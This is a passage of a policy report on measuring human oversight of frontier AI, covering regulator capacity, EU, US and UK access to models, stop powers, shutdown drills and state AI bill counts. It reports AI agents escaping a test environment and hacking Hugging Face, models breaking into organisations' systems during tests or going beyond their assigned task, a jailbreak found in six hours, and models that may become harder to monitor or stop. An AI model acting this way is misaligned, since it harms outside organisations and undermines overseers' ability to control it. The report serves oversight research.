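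The case suggests tracking who produces the safety evidence for AI as well as how many regulatory staff review it. If developers supplied 60 percent of the test results behind a regulator's decisions one year and 90 percent a few years later, the regulator would have become more dependent on them even if its headcount had not changed.

### Whether a small regulator can keep up

Small expert teams can do a lot. A team at the British institute broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. It published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information only three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

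These examples are good reasons not to treat a low ratio as proof of weak oversight, but they have limits. It takes less work to find one way past a model's safeguards than to establish that a company has met all its obligations, and less to send a request than to check the answer. The British institute is also small only by the industry's standards.

Outside experts can add capacity. The Commission has appointed 60 independent specialists to a scientific panel for two-year terms, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). Counting them as 60 extra staff would overstate their capacity, because if each gave ten days a year, they would supply 600 days of work, or fewer than three full-time employees. Their value is in rare expertise that the office could not hire. Christoph cautions that few independent evaluators are qualified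 to assess frontier models, so regulators may compete for the same people, some of whom also work for developers.

AI tools may eventually matter more than either. The British testers already use an algorithm that sends a chatbot thousands of prompts, more than any team could write by hand. Similar tools could compare a developer's documents with its test results and flag contradictions. If these tools double the work each inspector can do, a constant headcount would hide the improvement. But developers can use the same tools to produce models and paperwork faster, so the regulator's relative position might not change. An inspector who relies on an AI summary may also defer to it, as the data analysts deferred to Anthropic's agent. The summary may even come from a model made by the company under inspection.

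A seeded-error test would help measure how well a regulator's staff can evaluate developers' safety reports. An outside auditor could give the staff a set of reports, some with planted faults such as a missing test or a conclusion that the data do not support. The staff would review them with their usual tools and outside advice. If they found 80 percent of the faults one year and 50 percent of equally difficult ones two years later, the regulator's expertise would have declined, even if it had hired 40 more people in the meantime.

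## What governments are able to find out about frontier models

A few private companies hold most of the evidence about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. This evidence includes how they trained each model, what it did in tests and what their unreleased models can do. A regulator's specialists can judge only the evidence they receive, so how much a government can obtain is an indicator of human oversight. The amount can shrink when a president revokes a reporting order, or when a company stops volunteering information that no law requires it to disclose.

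### A scale of access

Governments can learn about frontier models in six ways. A scorer should treat each one separately, because delay and verification mean different things for an incident report than for a test.

| Level of access | What the government sees | Delay runs from | Verified when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | What the developer tells everyone | The model's release | An outsider has compared the public version with the full one |
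| Required reports | Facts that a law lists in advance, such as serious incidents | The incident, or the start of training | Someone has checked the report against the developer's logs |
| Answers to formal requests | Answers to questions that officials think to ask | The event the questions concern | Someone has checked the answers against the underlying records |
| Testing through an interface | How the model responds to the testers' own prompts | The model's release | The testers choose the tests and can publish the results |
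| Deeper access to the model and its code | Source code, internal workings, or the model with its safeguards off | The model's release | The testers can confirm which version they have |
| Inspection of unreleased models | Models that only the company's own staff use | The first use inside the company | The inspectors have a full list of such models |

Each level then gets a score from 0 to 2 on five properties:

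- Legal compulsion is 0 if a developer may refuse, 1 if the duty is incomplete or disputed, and 2 if the government can enforce it with a penalty.
- Coverage is 0, 1 or 2 if the government gets the information from none, some or all of the developers on a list fixed in advance.
- Delay scores 2 if the information arrives within a month, 1 if it arrives within six months, and 0 if it takes longer or outsiders cannot tell.
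- Independent verification is 0 if the government has only the developer's word, 1 if an evaluator chosen by the developer has checked the evidence, and 2 if the government or an evaluator of its own choosing has done so.
- Actual use is 0 if the government learned nothing this way in the past year, 1 if it did so occasionally, and 2 if it did so routinely.

A government can have a deep level of access without having the shallower ones. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute has tested a model with its safeguards turned off, but has no legal power to demand documents.

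### The EU's powers, step by step

Until August 2026 the European Commission also relied on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. In May 2026 OpenAI offered it access to a new model, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, according to a report carried by the American radio station KFGO. A Commission spokesman said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began, it would make sure to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model "if needed" (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

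The AI Office's powers over providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act began on 2 August. Christoph explains that the Act arranges these powers in order of severity. Under Article 91, the Office can require a provider to hand over technical documentation, summaries of training data and other records.

If that information is insufficient, or if the office's scientific panel issues a formal alert about a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an API (the interface through which other software sends prompts to the model) or other technical means, including source code.

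Article 93 lets the office act on what it finds by telling a provider to meet its obligations, reduce a risk or, in the most serious cases, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before using Article 92 or 93, the office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

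Fines support all three powers. For a provider with worldwide annual turnover *T*, the maximum fine is

*F* = the larger of 0.03 × *T* and €15 million.

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to 3 percent of it (€300 million), while one with a turnover of €100 million could owe up to 15 percent (€15 million).

Coverage is narrower than the articles suggest. Companies generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. The office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", which may produce information sooner than a formal demand but give outsiders little to count. Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access* notes that the Act also does not require companies to submit models for review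 before launch.

#### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). It asked the 30 or so companies about copyright, but sent safety questions only to some developers of the most advanced models, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Commissioner Virkkunen said the office had left out others because it was already in close contact with them.

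The office asked good questions about safety. They covered how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, which the company can be fined for ignoring. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to Mätzler. These can alert officials to issues they would not otherwise know to ask about.

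During the summer, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. Foo (2026) reported for Reuters that both developers told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. The AI Office later judged the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. By 9 October it had sent both companies requests about the attacks (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

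In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December it was still assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information", so it had apparently not yet used Article 92 or 93 against either company.

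The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both hacks happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers contested the Act's scope. The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their own research. If it loses that argument, a developer could withhold information about a model during the months when only its own staff use it, even though the wording of Articles 91 to 93 would not have changed.

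### Access in the United States

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the federal government about their training plans, their safety test results, and how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial supplies for national defense. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

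Judged by the five questions for separating erosion from deregulation, the revocation was fairly clearly a real loss of oversight, but one that is easy to reverse. It reduced what officials could see but did not remove a means of correction, because the original order had not let them stop a model. Neither the revocation nor the original order followed a public debate or a vote in Congress. A later president could restore the duty by signing a new order, but this would not recover any records that companies did not keep in the meantime.

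Voluntary testing is a partial replacement. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, inherited this work. Testing can reveal things a company would not think to report, but an agreement lasts only as long as both sides want it. In mid-2026 the White House was considering compulsory government review of the most powerful models before wide release, according to Blockport. By October, Anthropic and other companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

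Two states have put reporting duties into law. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally, so the law covers some unreleased models. But its definition of a critical incident depends largely on death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a case in which an AI agent hacked a company during a test and injured nobody might not qualify.

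New York's RAISE Act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it did not yet require any reports. Congress could preempt both this law and California's. A national score should record state laws separately from federal access, because a report to California's emergency services office doesn't necessarily reach federal testers.

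### What British testers get without legal powers

Britain has some of the deepest access to frontier models of any government, and it gets that access entirely by agreement with developers. Its AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its general releases. In each run, the institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

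The institute published its findings on 4 August, and Anthropic published its own analysis in October. The institute had chosen the test and seen the results itself, so it did not need to rely on a developer's summary. On the access scale, this case should score 2 for independent verification. It should score 0 for legal compulsion because the institute could not compel Anthropic to supply its next model.

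### What a published report leaves out

A government with neither testers nor legal powers has to rely on what developers publish. A review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, shows how much this can miss. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models is low. That review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assessed the report's internal version.

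Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", where misalignment means a model having aims its developer did not intend. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official who read only the public version could have reached the same conclusion about overall risk but trusted the monitoring too much.

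For their review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Anthropic also volunteered for scrutiny, so the review does not show how far other developers' public documents differ from their internal ones. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered more companies, assessing the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

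In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. With more data, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). A government would want a finding like this early, but METR got its access by contract, and the terms of such contracts determine whether any regulator also sees the evidence.

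Outside scrutiny can also help a company find incidents it has missed. Anthropic first found the three summer break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' tests. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it noticed a set it had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). If a regulator had asked in July, Anthropic could truthfully have reported only three incidents. The fourth scores 0 for delay on the access scale because more than six months passed before even the company knew about it.

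### A discovery the government could not have asked about

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had found them in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reported that three federal bodies had confirmed on 2 December that American companies "have disclosed discoveries".

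The companies seem to have behaved responsibly, and the government got very valuable information. But officials learned of the weaknesses because the companies chose to tell them. Officials could not have made a formal request for the information unless somebody already suspected the discovery. A duty to report incidents might not have covered it, because a model that solves a mathematical problem during a test has not malfunctioned or hurt anyone. A law covering such cases would have to require companies to report dangerous capabilities, including those of unreleased models.

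Outsiders also cannot score the case for delay. The statement describes the reporting as prompt, but the companies are withholding the exact dates of discovery for security reasons, so the government could have heard days or months later. An official body with security clearance could record the delay and publish only whether it was longer than 30 days.

### Scoring the EU and the United States

Legal compulsion is the easiest of the five properties to score, because it depends mainly on published law. The table compares the EU with the US federal government in December 2024, before the executive order was revoked, and in December 2026. It leaves out state laws and general powers such as congressional subpoenas.

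| Level of access | EU, 2024 | EU, 2026 | US federal, 2024 | US federal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Required reports | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Answers to formal requests | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Testing through an interface | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Deeper access | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Unreleased models | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The EU scores 0 throughout 2024 because its rules for general-purpose models did not yet apply. It scores 1 for unreleased models because the research exemption is disputed. The United States scores 1 in 2024 because it had a reporting duty but never adopted the detailed rule to implement it.

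The EU's total rises from 0 to 11 out of 12, and the United States' total falls from 1 to 0. These totals are misleading because they give a duty to publish a summary the same weight as access to source code. They also measure only law, so Britain would score 0 in every row at both dates, although its testers have probably learned more about some models than the AI Office has.

The other four properties correct some of this. The EU's formal questions about the summer's hacks score 1 for coverage, because they went to two developers, and 1 for delay, because the Commission had replies by early December about incidents that the companies had disclosed in July. Verification scores 0 until someone checks the replies. An open letter that Uuk describes similarly complains that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. Actual use scores 1. The EU therefore gets 2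 for its power to ask and a total of 3 out of 8 on these four properties.

A scorer should publish all five numbers for each level. If the Commission lost the argument over research, the compulsion score for unreleased models would fall from 1 to 0 on the day of the ruling. If developers began answering more slowly, the delay score would fall even though the law had not changed.

### Secrets, security and unread files

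Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold information. Details of how a company trained a model could help its competitors, and a description of a weak safeguard could help an attacker. In its November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)).

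These are stronger reasons for keeping information from the public than from a regulator. Tax authorities and drug regulators routinely read trade secrets under a duty of confidentiality, and the AI Act places a similar duty on officials. A score should therefore record government access and public access separately. Wider redactions reduce public access, but they reduce government access only if the government relies on the public version.

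METR's contract let it say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the missing material mattered to the conclusions. If every evaluator published such a statement, an analyst could track the share of assessments in which important evidence stayed secret. The analyst would also need to report the number of assessments, because a company could keep that share low by commissioning fewer.

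Security is a better argument against the deepest levels of access. Each additional copy of a model's weights is another copy that could be stolen. The British test of Mythos 5 also harmed outsiders, partly because the institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet, a practice it has since dropped. A government might reasonably inspect a model on the developer's premises and keep no copy. The scale should give full credit for this, because the inspectors still learn what they need.

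Giving governments access to more records helps only if someone reads them. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 153,000 hours, or 96 years at 1,600 working hours a year. The 71 people in the AI Office's two most relevant units would need about 16 months if they did nothing else.

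A regulator that received such an archive would have to sample it or use AI to search it. It might score well on coverage while its staff understood very little. The number of documents received is therefore a poor indicator. A better one is the share of replies that staff finish assessing within a fixed time, such as 90 days, together with the number they check against raw records. The Commission could begin with the replies it received from OpenAI and Anthropic.

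## Whether an AI system could still be switched off or replaced

A regulator that finds a serious fault in a developer's records can prevent harm only if someone can stop the system. Stopping it requires legal authority to order a stop, a technical means of doing so, and a way for people to manage without the system. An institution can lose one of these and keep the others. For example, the invented benefits agency is free to cancel its supplier's contract, but it has no other way to pay claimants.

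| Condition | Measure | Sign of decline | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | A list of who may order a stop, of what, and on what conditions | A legislature repeals a power or makes it harder to use | Officials may hold a power and never use it |
| Technical reach | The share of computing capacity and of model copies that an order can reach | Chips or copies move out of reach | A small remainder may be enough to keep a system running |
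| Tolerable interruption | The time and cost of restoring the service by other means | Replacement takes longer or costs more | Without a test, the figures are guesses |

Averaging the three would be a mistake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that an aggregate score can hide inadequate protection in one critical place behind improvements elsewhere.

### Who may order a stop

Few AI laws give anyone this power. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in seven. Only three of the seven, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system in operation. A list of the main powers might begin like this:

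| Place | Power | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The Commission can have a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled under Article 93 | The provider's model breaks the rules or poses a serious risk |
| EU | An organisation using a high-risk system must suspend its own use, once those rules apply | It has reason to think the system presents a risk |
| South Korea | The head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body, though the recipient may refuse for good cause |
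| Vietnam | State agencies can require a temporary suspension or recall | A serious incident |
| China | Regulators can order a generative AI service suspended | The provider refuses to correct a violation, or the circumstances are serious |

The United States has no AI-specific power of this kind, but its government caused one of the largest stops of 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Because the company could not sort its users by nationality, it withdrew both models from everyone. The government lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports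 that Fable 5 returned to general use, while Mythos 5 returned only to approved American organisations.

The list therefore has to include general powers over exports, emergencies and government purchasing. But these powers may be poorly suited to the problem. The June order did not cover American users, but they lost access to the models too because Anthropic could not tell who they were. Anthropic also complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. The AI Kill Switch Act, which was introduced in Congress in July but has not passed, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a running system shut down after a defined incident.

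Ending a contract is simpler, because a government needs no special law to stop using a product. It can also set conditions for its own agencies, as it did with the April 2026 deadline to comply or stop. These powers apply only to the government's own use, so the supplier can keep serving everyone else.

Perez studied 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80 percent of them. In 632 cases a stop was possible but nobody made one, and in 506 of these the missing element was legal authority. Where the harm was physical or the system was an AI agent, the missing element was usually technical. Two language models classified the incidents, and the result depends heavily on Perez's decision to treat deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap. Even so, the difference between agents and other systems is a good reason to keep the legal and technical measures separate.

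A list of powers also cannot show whether anyone would use them. Perez describes an accident at a Massachusetts railway station in February 2026, when a man's clothing caught in an escalator. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the stop button, though any of them could have. He died ten days later. A list of stopping powers should therefore record when officials last used each one, or at least practised using it.

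### What an order can reach

Anthropic could withdraw its models within hours because they run on servers it controls or rents, and customers never hold the weights. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. Sharing the weights with a limited group is somewhat safer than releasing them openly, because authorities might be able to stop them spreading further, but nobody could rule out that a member had made another copy. Even a developer that never released a model could not prove that it had deleted every copy, since ordinary training creates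 many.

Barnett sorts fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by how reversible they are. Four are reversible, six are difficult to reverse, and five are almost impossible to reverse. Barnett rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

Most released models are not dangerous in this sense, and publishing weights lets outside researchers examine a model without the developer's permission. An indicator should record this gain in access as well as the government's loss of reach over copies of the model. But on the day of release, the share of copies a government can reach falls from nearly all to an unknown figure, and no later law can restore it.

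The share of computing capacity that a government could shut down is easier to estimate, because relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI chips, measured by performance. The number of chips it could not shut down matters as much as this percentage, because even a small remainder can run many copies of a model. If a government could shut down 95 percent of one million chips, the other 50,000 could still run 6,250 copies of a model that needs eight chips per copy.

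*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades the tools for a halt by how ready they are. Monitoring or restricting AI at the data-centre level faces no technological hurdle. Doing the same on personal computers, or through controls built into chips, gets the lowest grade. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Cloud companies can already suspend a customer's account, but the customer can move to a provider in another country, and suspension doesn't affect computers on the customer's own premises.

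AI agents are harder to stop than chatbots because their parts run in different places. Perez identifies six points at which someone could intervene:

- the model itself
- the agent's connections to outside tools
- the server running the agent's program
- the servers running the model
- the processors
- the power supply

If the developer stops an AI agent's model from producing new output, other systems may still carry out instructions the model has already issued. Cutting the power at a data centre may destroy logs that investigators need. Neither step cancels a payment already made or recalls a message already sent. Different companies may control the points where an agent can be stopped, and Perez found no law that provides for stopping an agent at several of them at once.

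A government that wants an AI system switched off also has to know whom to order. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI took another four days to trace the attack to its own agents, about 700 of which had taken part. Until then, full legal authority over OpenAI would have been of little use to a government.

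*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers using a global internet shutdown, an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, or specialised AI to fight a hostile AI system that had already spread around the world. Barnett doubts that even these measures would be certain to work, because some data centres are shielded against a pulse. An option that would do so much damage should not count as technical reach. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers also do not know whether people could stop a model that tried to avoid being stopped.

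### What happened when governments withdrew AI

Actual withdrawals are the best evidence of how disruptive it is to switch off a system. In an audit of nine government algorithms, the Netherlands Court of Audit described what happened after the country's Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets. Civil servants had to do more work by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. Although the auditors had found serious faults in six of the nine algorithms, they noted that switching one off carries risks too. The bank could still do the work, which suggests the interruption was tolerable, but the auditors gave no figures for the extra hours or the missed warnings. An agency that withdraws a system should publish both.

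The US government's removal of Anthropic's products was much larger. The company wanted contract terms barring the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using them for "all lawful purposes". On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was labelling the company a supply-chain risk (Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026)). A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

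The main exemption gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Anthropic's models, while most agencies had to stop immediately (Werner, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Anthropic Ties Over Dispute on Military Use*). Civilian agencies probably had less to remove. Government Executive found Claude named only 25 times in the 2025 federal inventory, which excludes the Pentagon. The military was using Claude in operations in Iran, and its chief AI officer said in March that even starting the transition there would take more than a month (Bloomberg, 2026, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*). Parts of the National Security Agency had access to Mythos 5 until June (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*).

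Staff and contractors expected the removal to be slow. In a March Reuters report carried by Air Force Times (2026), one contractor's chief executive said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The software company Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, its platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, because some of its workflows were built with Anthropic's coding tool. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel. Others delayed the removal, and one agency's chief information officer planned to proceed slowly in the hope of a settlement.

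The Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's tools went faster than the pessimists expected but missed its deadline. By 10 September, about 90 percent of the work on classified systems had moved to other models, a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, told reporters (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven had moved "months ago". On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026)). The plan had been to finish by the end of August, but Claude was built into several systems, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. The whole process took a little over seven months, whereas Anthropic had cut off every user of two models within hours in June.

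Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI replaced Claude. Scientific American reported that OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. Palantir's technology chief said in October that the change had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*), and Michael said that many Maven users preferred the new models. Both had reason to present the change as a success, and staff who liked Claude had reason to complain. Nobody has published figures on lost work or errors.

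The case shows that a large military can change AI suppliers in well under a year. It is much weaker evidence on whether the military could manage without AI, since the replacements were other AI models. The Pentagon also had time for a phase-out because the dispute was over terms. If it had found a dangerous fault in Claude, it could not have waited seven months. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake.

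### What a shutdown drill would measure

Banks and grid operators run tests to learn how long they would take to recover from a failure. A bank sets a recovery time objective, the longest a service may stay down, and tests whether its backup systems can meet it. Grid operators practise a "black start", in which they restart power stations without electricity from the rest of the grid.

A public agency could test whether an AI system can still be switched off by turning it off in one office for a few days. The agency would record how long the order took to reach the people who could carry it out, and when they confirmed that the system had stopped. It would also record which other services failed unexpectedly, how many cases staff decided without the system, and how accurate those decisions were.

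The number of unaided decisions is the most useful result, because it shows how long the agency could last. Let *a* be the number of claims that arrive each day, *m* the number staff can decide without AI, and *t* the length of the outage in days. As long as *a* is larger than *m*, the backlog is

*B* = (*a* − *m*) × *t*.

If the restored system can handle *c* claims a day, clearing the backlog takes *B* ÷ (*c* − *a*) days.

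Suppose an office receives 1,000 claims a day and its staff can decide 400 of them without the AI system. A ten-day outage leaves a backlog of 6,000 claims. If the office can then handle 1,200 claims a day, it needs another 30 working days to catch up. If it can tolerate a backlog of at most 3,000, the outage can last no more than five days. If the office had to work without a system while it replaced its supplier, and this took about 150 working days, as it did at the Pentagon, 90,000 people would be left waiting.

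Repeated drills would reveal a trend. If staff had been able to decide 700 claims a day at the previous drill, the office could have gone ten days without the AI system, twice as long as it can now. That decline may have happened without any change in the law or the AI system.

If managers know the date of a drill in advance, they can bring in extra staff or postpone difficult cases, which can make the agency look better prepared than it is. Unannounced drills would be more realistic but could delay payments to people who need them. A sensible agency would start with a small office and keep the AI system ready to restart.

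Discussion exercises test how people make decisions. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants acted as senior US national security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to establish who was behind it. This kind of exercise helps prepare officials to give the right order, but it cannot show whether a benefits office would still pay people the morning after its AI system was switched off. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) call for emergency response plans that are easy to put into effect, and a live drill is the most direct way to check that they are.

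### Dependence as the price of useful infrastructure

Some people would say that none of this is unique to AI. Cities cannot function without electricity, and few people regard that as a loss of freedom. The Dutch auditors similarly said that the government could not carry out its policies without algorithms, which make millions of decisions every month. Keeping a fallback also costs money, because the benefits agency would have to keep paying caseworkers it rarely needed in case of an outage.

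The comparison with electricity is a good argument against treating dependence itself as erosion. But people accept their dependence on electricity partly because hospitals have generators and the grid has many power stations. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues for making this kind of resilience a core part of national AI strategy. Having several AI suppliers helps, as the Pentagon found, but it protects less than it seems to if their models share data, infrastructure or flaws.

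The comparison with electricity is also imperfect, because a power cut is obvious and everyone wants the power back, whereas a faulty AI system may go on issuing plausible decisions. Someone then has to choose to switch it off, and dependence on the system makes that choice harder. Barnett expects the same problem for whole countries, where the immediate drawbacks of restraint will be easier to see than the risks it prevents.

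It makes sense to require a fallback only where an interruption would do serious harm. An agency can go a month without a tool that summarises documents, but it should know how it would pay pensions next week if the AI system it uses to pay them were switched off.

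## Legislation, and federal limits on state AI laws

Legislatures decide who may order an AI system to stop and whether an agency must be able to work without one. The number of AI bills they introduce or pass is easy to collect, but it is a poor indicator of human oversight because most bills fail, many of those that pass do very little, and one clause in a federal law can override many state laws.

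### What bill counts measure

American state legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144, up from 634 and 99 in 2024, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy* by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. The number of bills nearly doubled and the number of laws rose by 45 percent, but the share of bills that became law fell from about 16 to 12 percent. The data could therefore be cited as evidence of a surge in regulation or of growing resistance to it.

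Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports a New York University centre's count of 109 AI laws enacted by 1 July 2026, slightly behind the previous year's pace, plus 28 laws on data centres. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from a group that lobbies for start-ups, reports more than 1,500 bills in 45 states. The two figures can't safely be used to calculate the share of bills enacted, because the two groups may define an AI bill differently.

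The number of AI bills counted depends heavily on the definition used. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 589 bills on private-sector AI in 2025, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted 210, less than a fifth of MultiState's total. It left out hundreds of bills that only mention AI in passing, update criminal codes, support job training or set up task forces.

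The number of bills introduced in a state is also a weak indicator of what the state will do. Across the five most common subjects in 2025, New York considered 76 bills and passed relatively few, while Texas considered 41 and enacted more than a quarter of them (AEI's *More Than 1000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*).

These counts have become part of the political argument. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, cited "1,200" bills introduced in 2026 as evidence that the fifty states were each taking a different approach. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a think tank, replied that the number did not reflect state policy, because states had enacted only 136 of the 1,136 bills in an earlier MultiState count.

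Weighting the counts is of limited help. The AI Policy Tracker (2026) gives each state three points per enacted law and one per pending bill, subtracts one per vetoed bill, and then adjusts for how recent and broad the measures are. Before those adjustments, a state with one law and twelve pending bills scores 15, while a state with four laws and no pending bills scores 12. The formula also has no term for a law that weakens an earlier one.

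### Colorado's three laws

In 2024, Colorado enacted an AI Act that covered "high-risk" systems used in consequential decisions, such as hiring and lending. The act would have required developers and users of these systems to assess and manage the risk of discrimination. No state passed a similarly broad law in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

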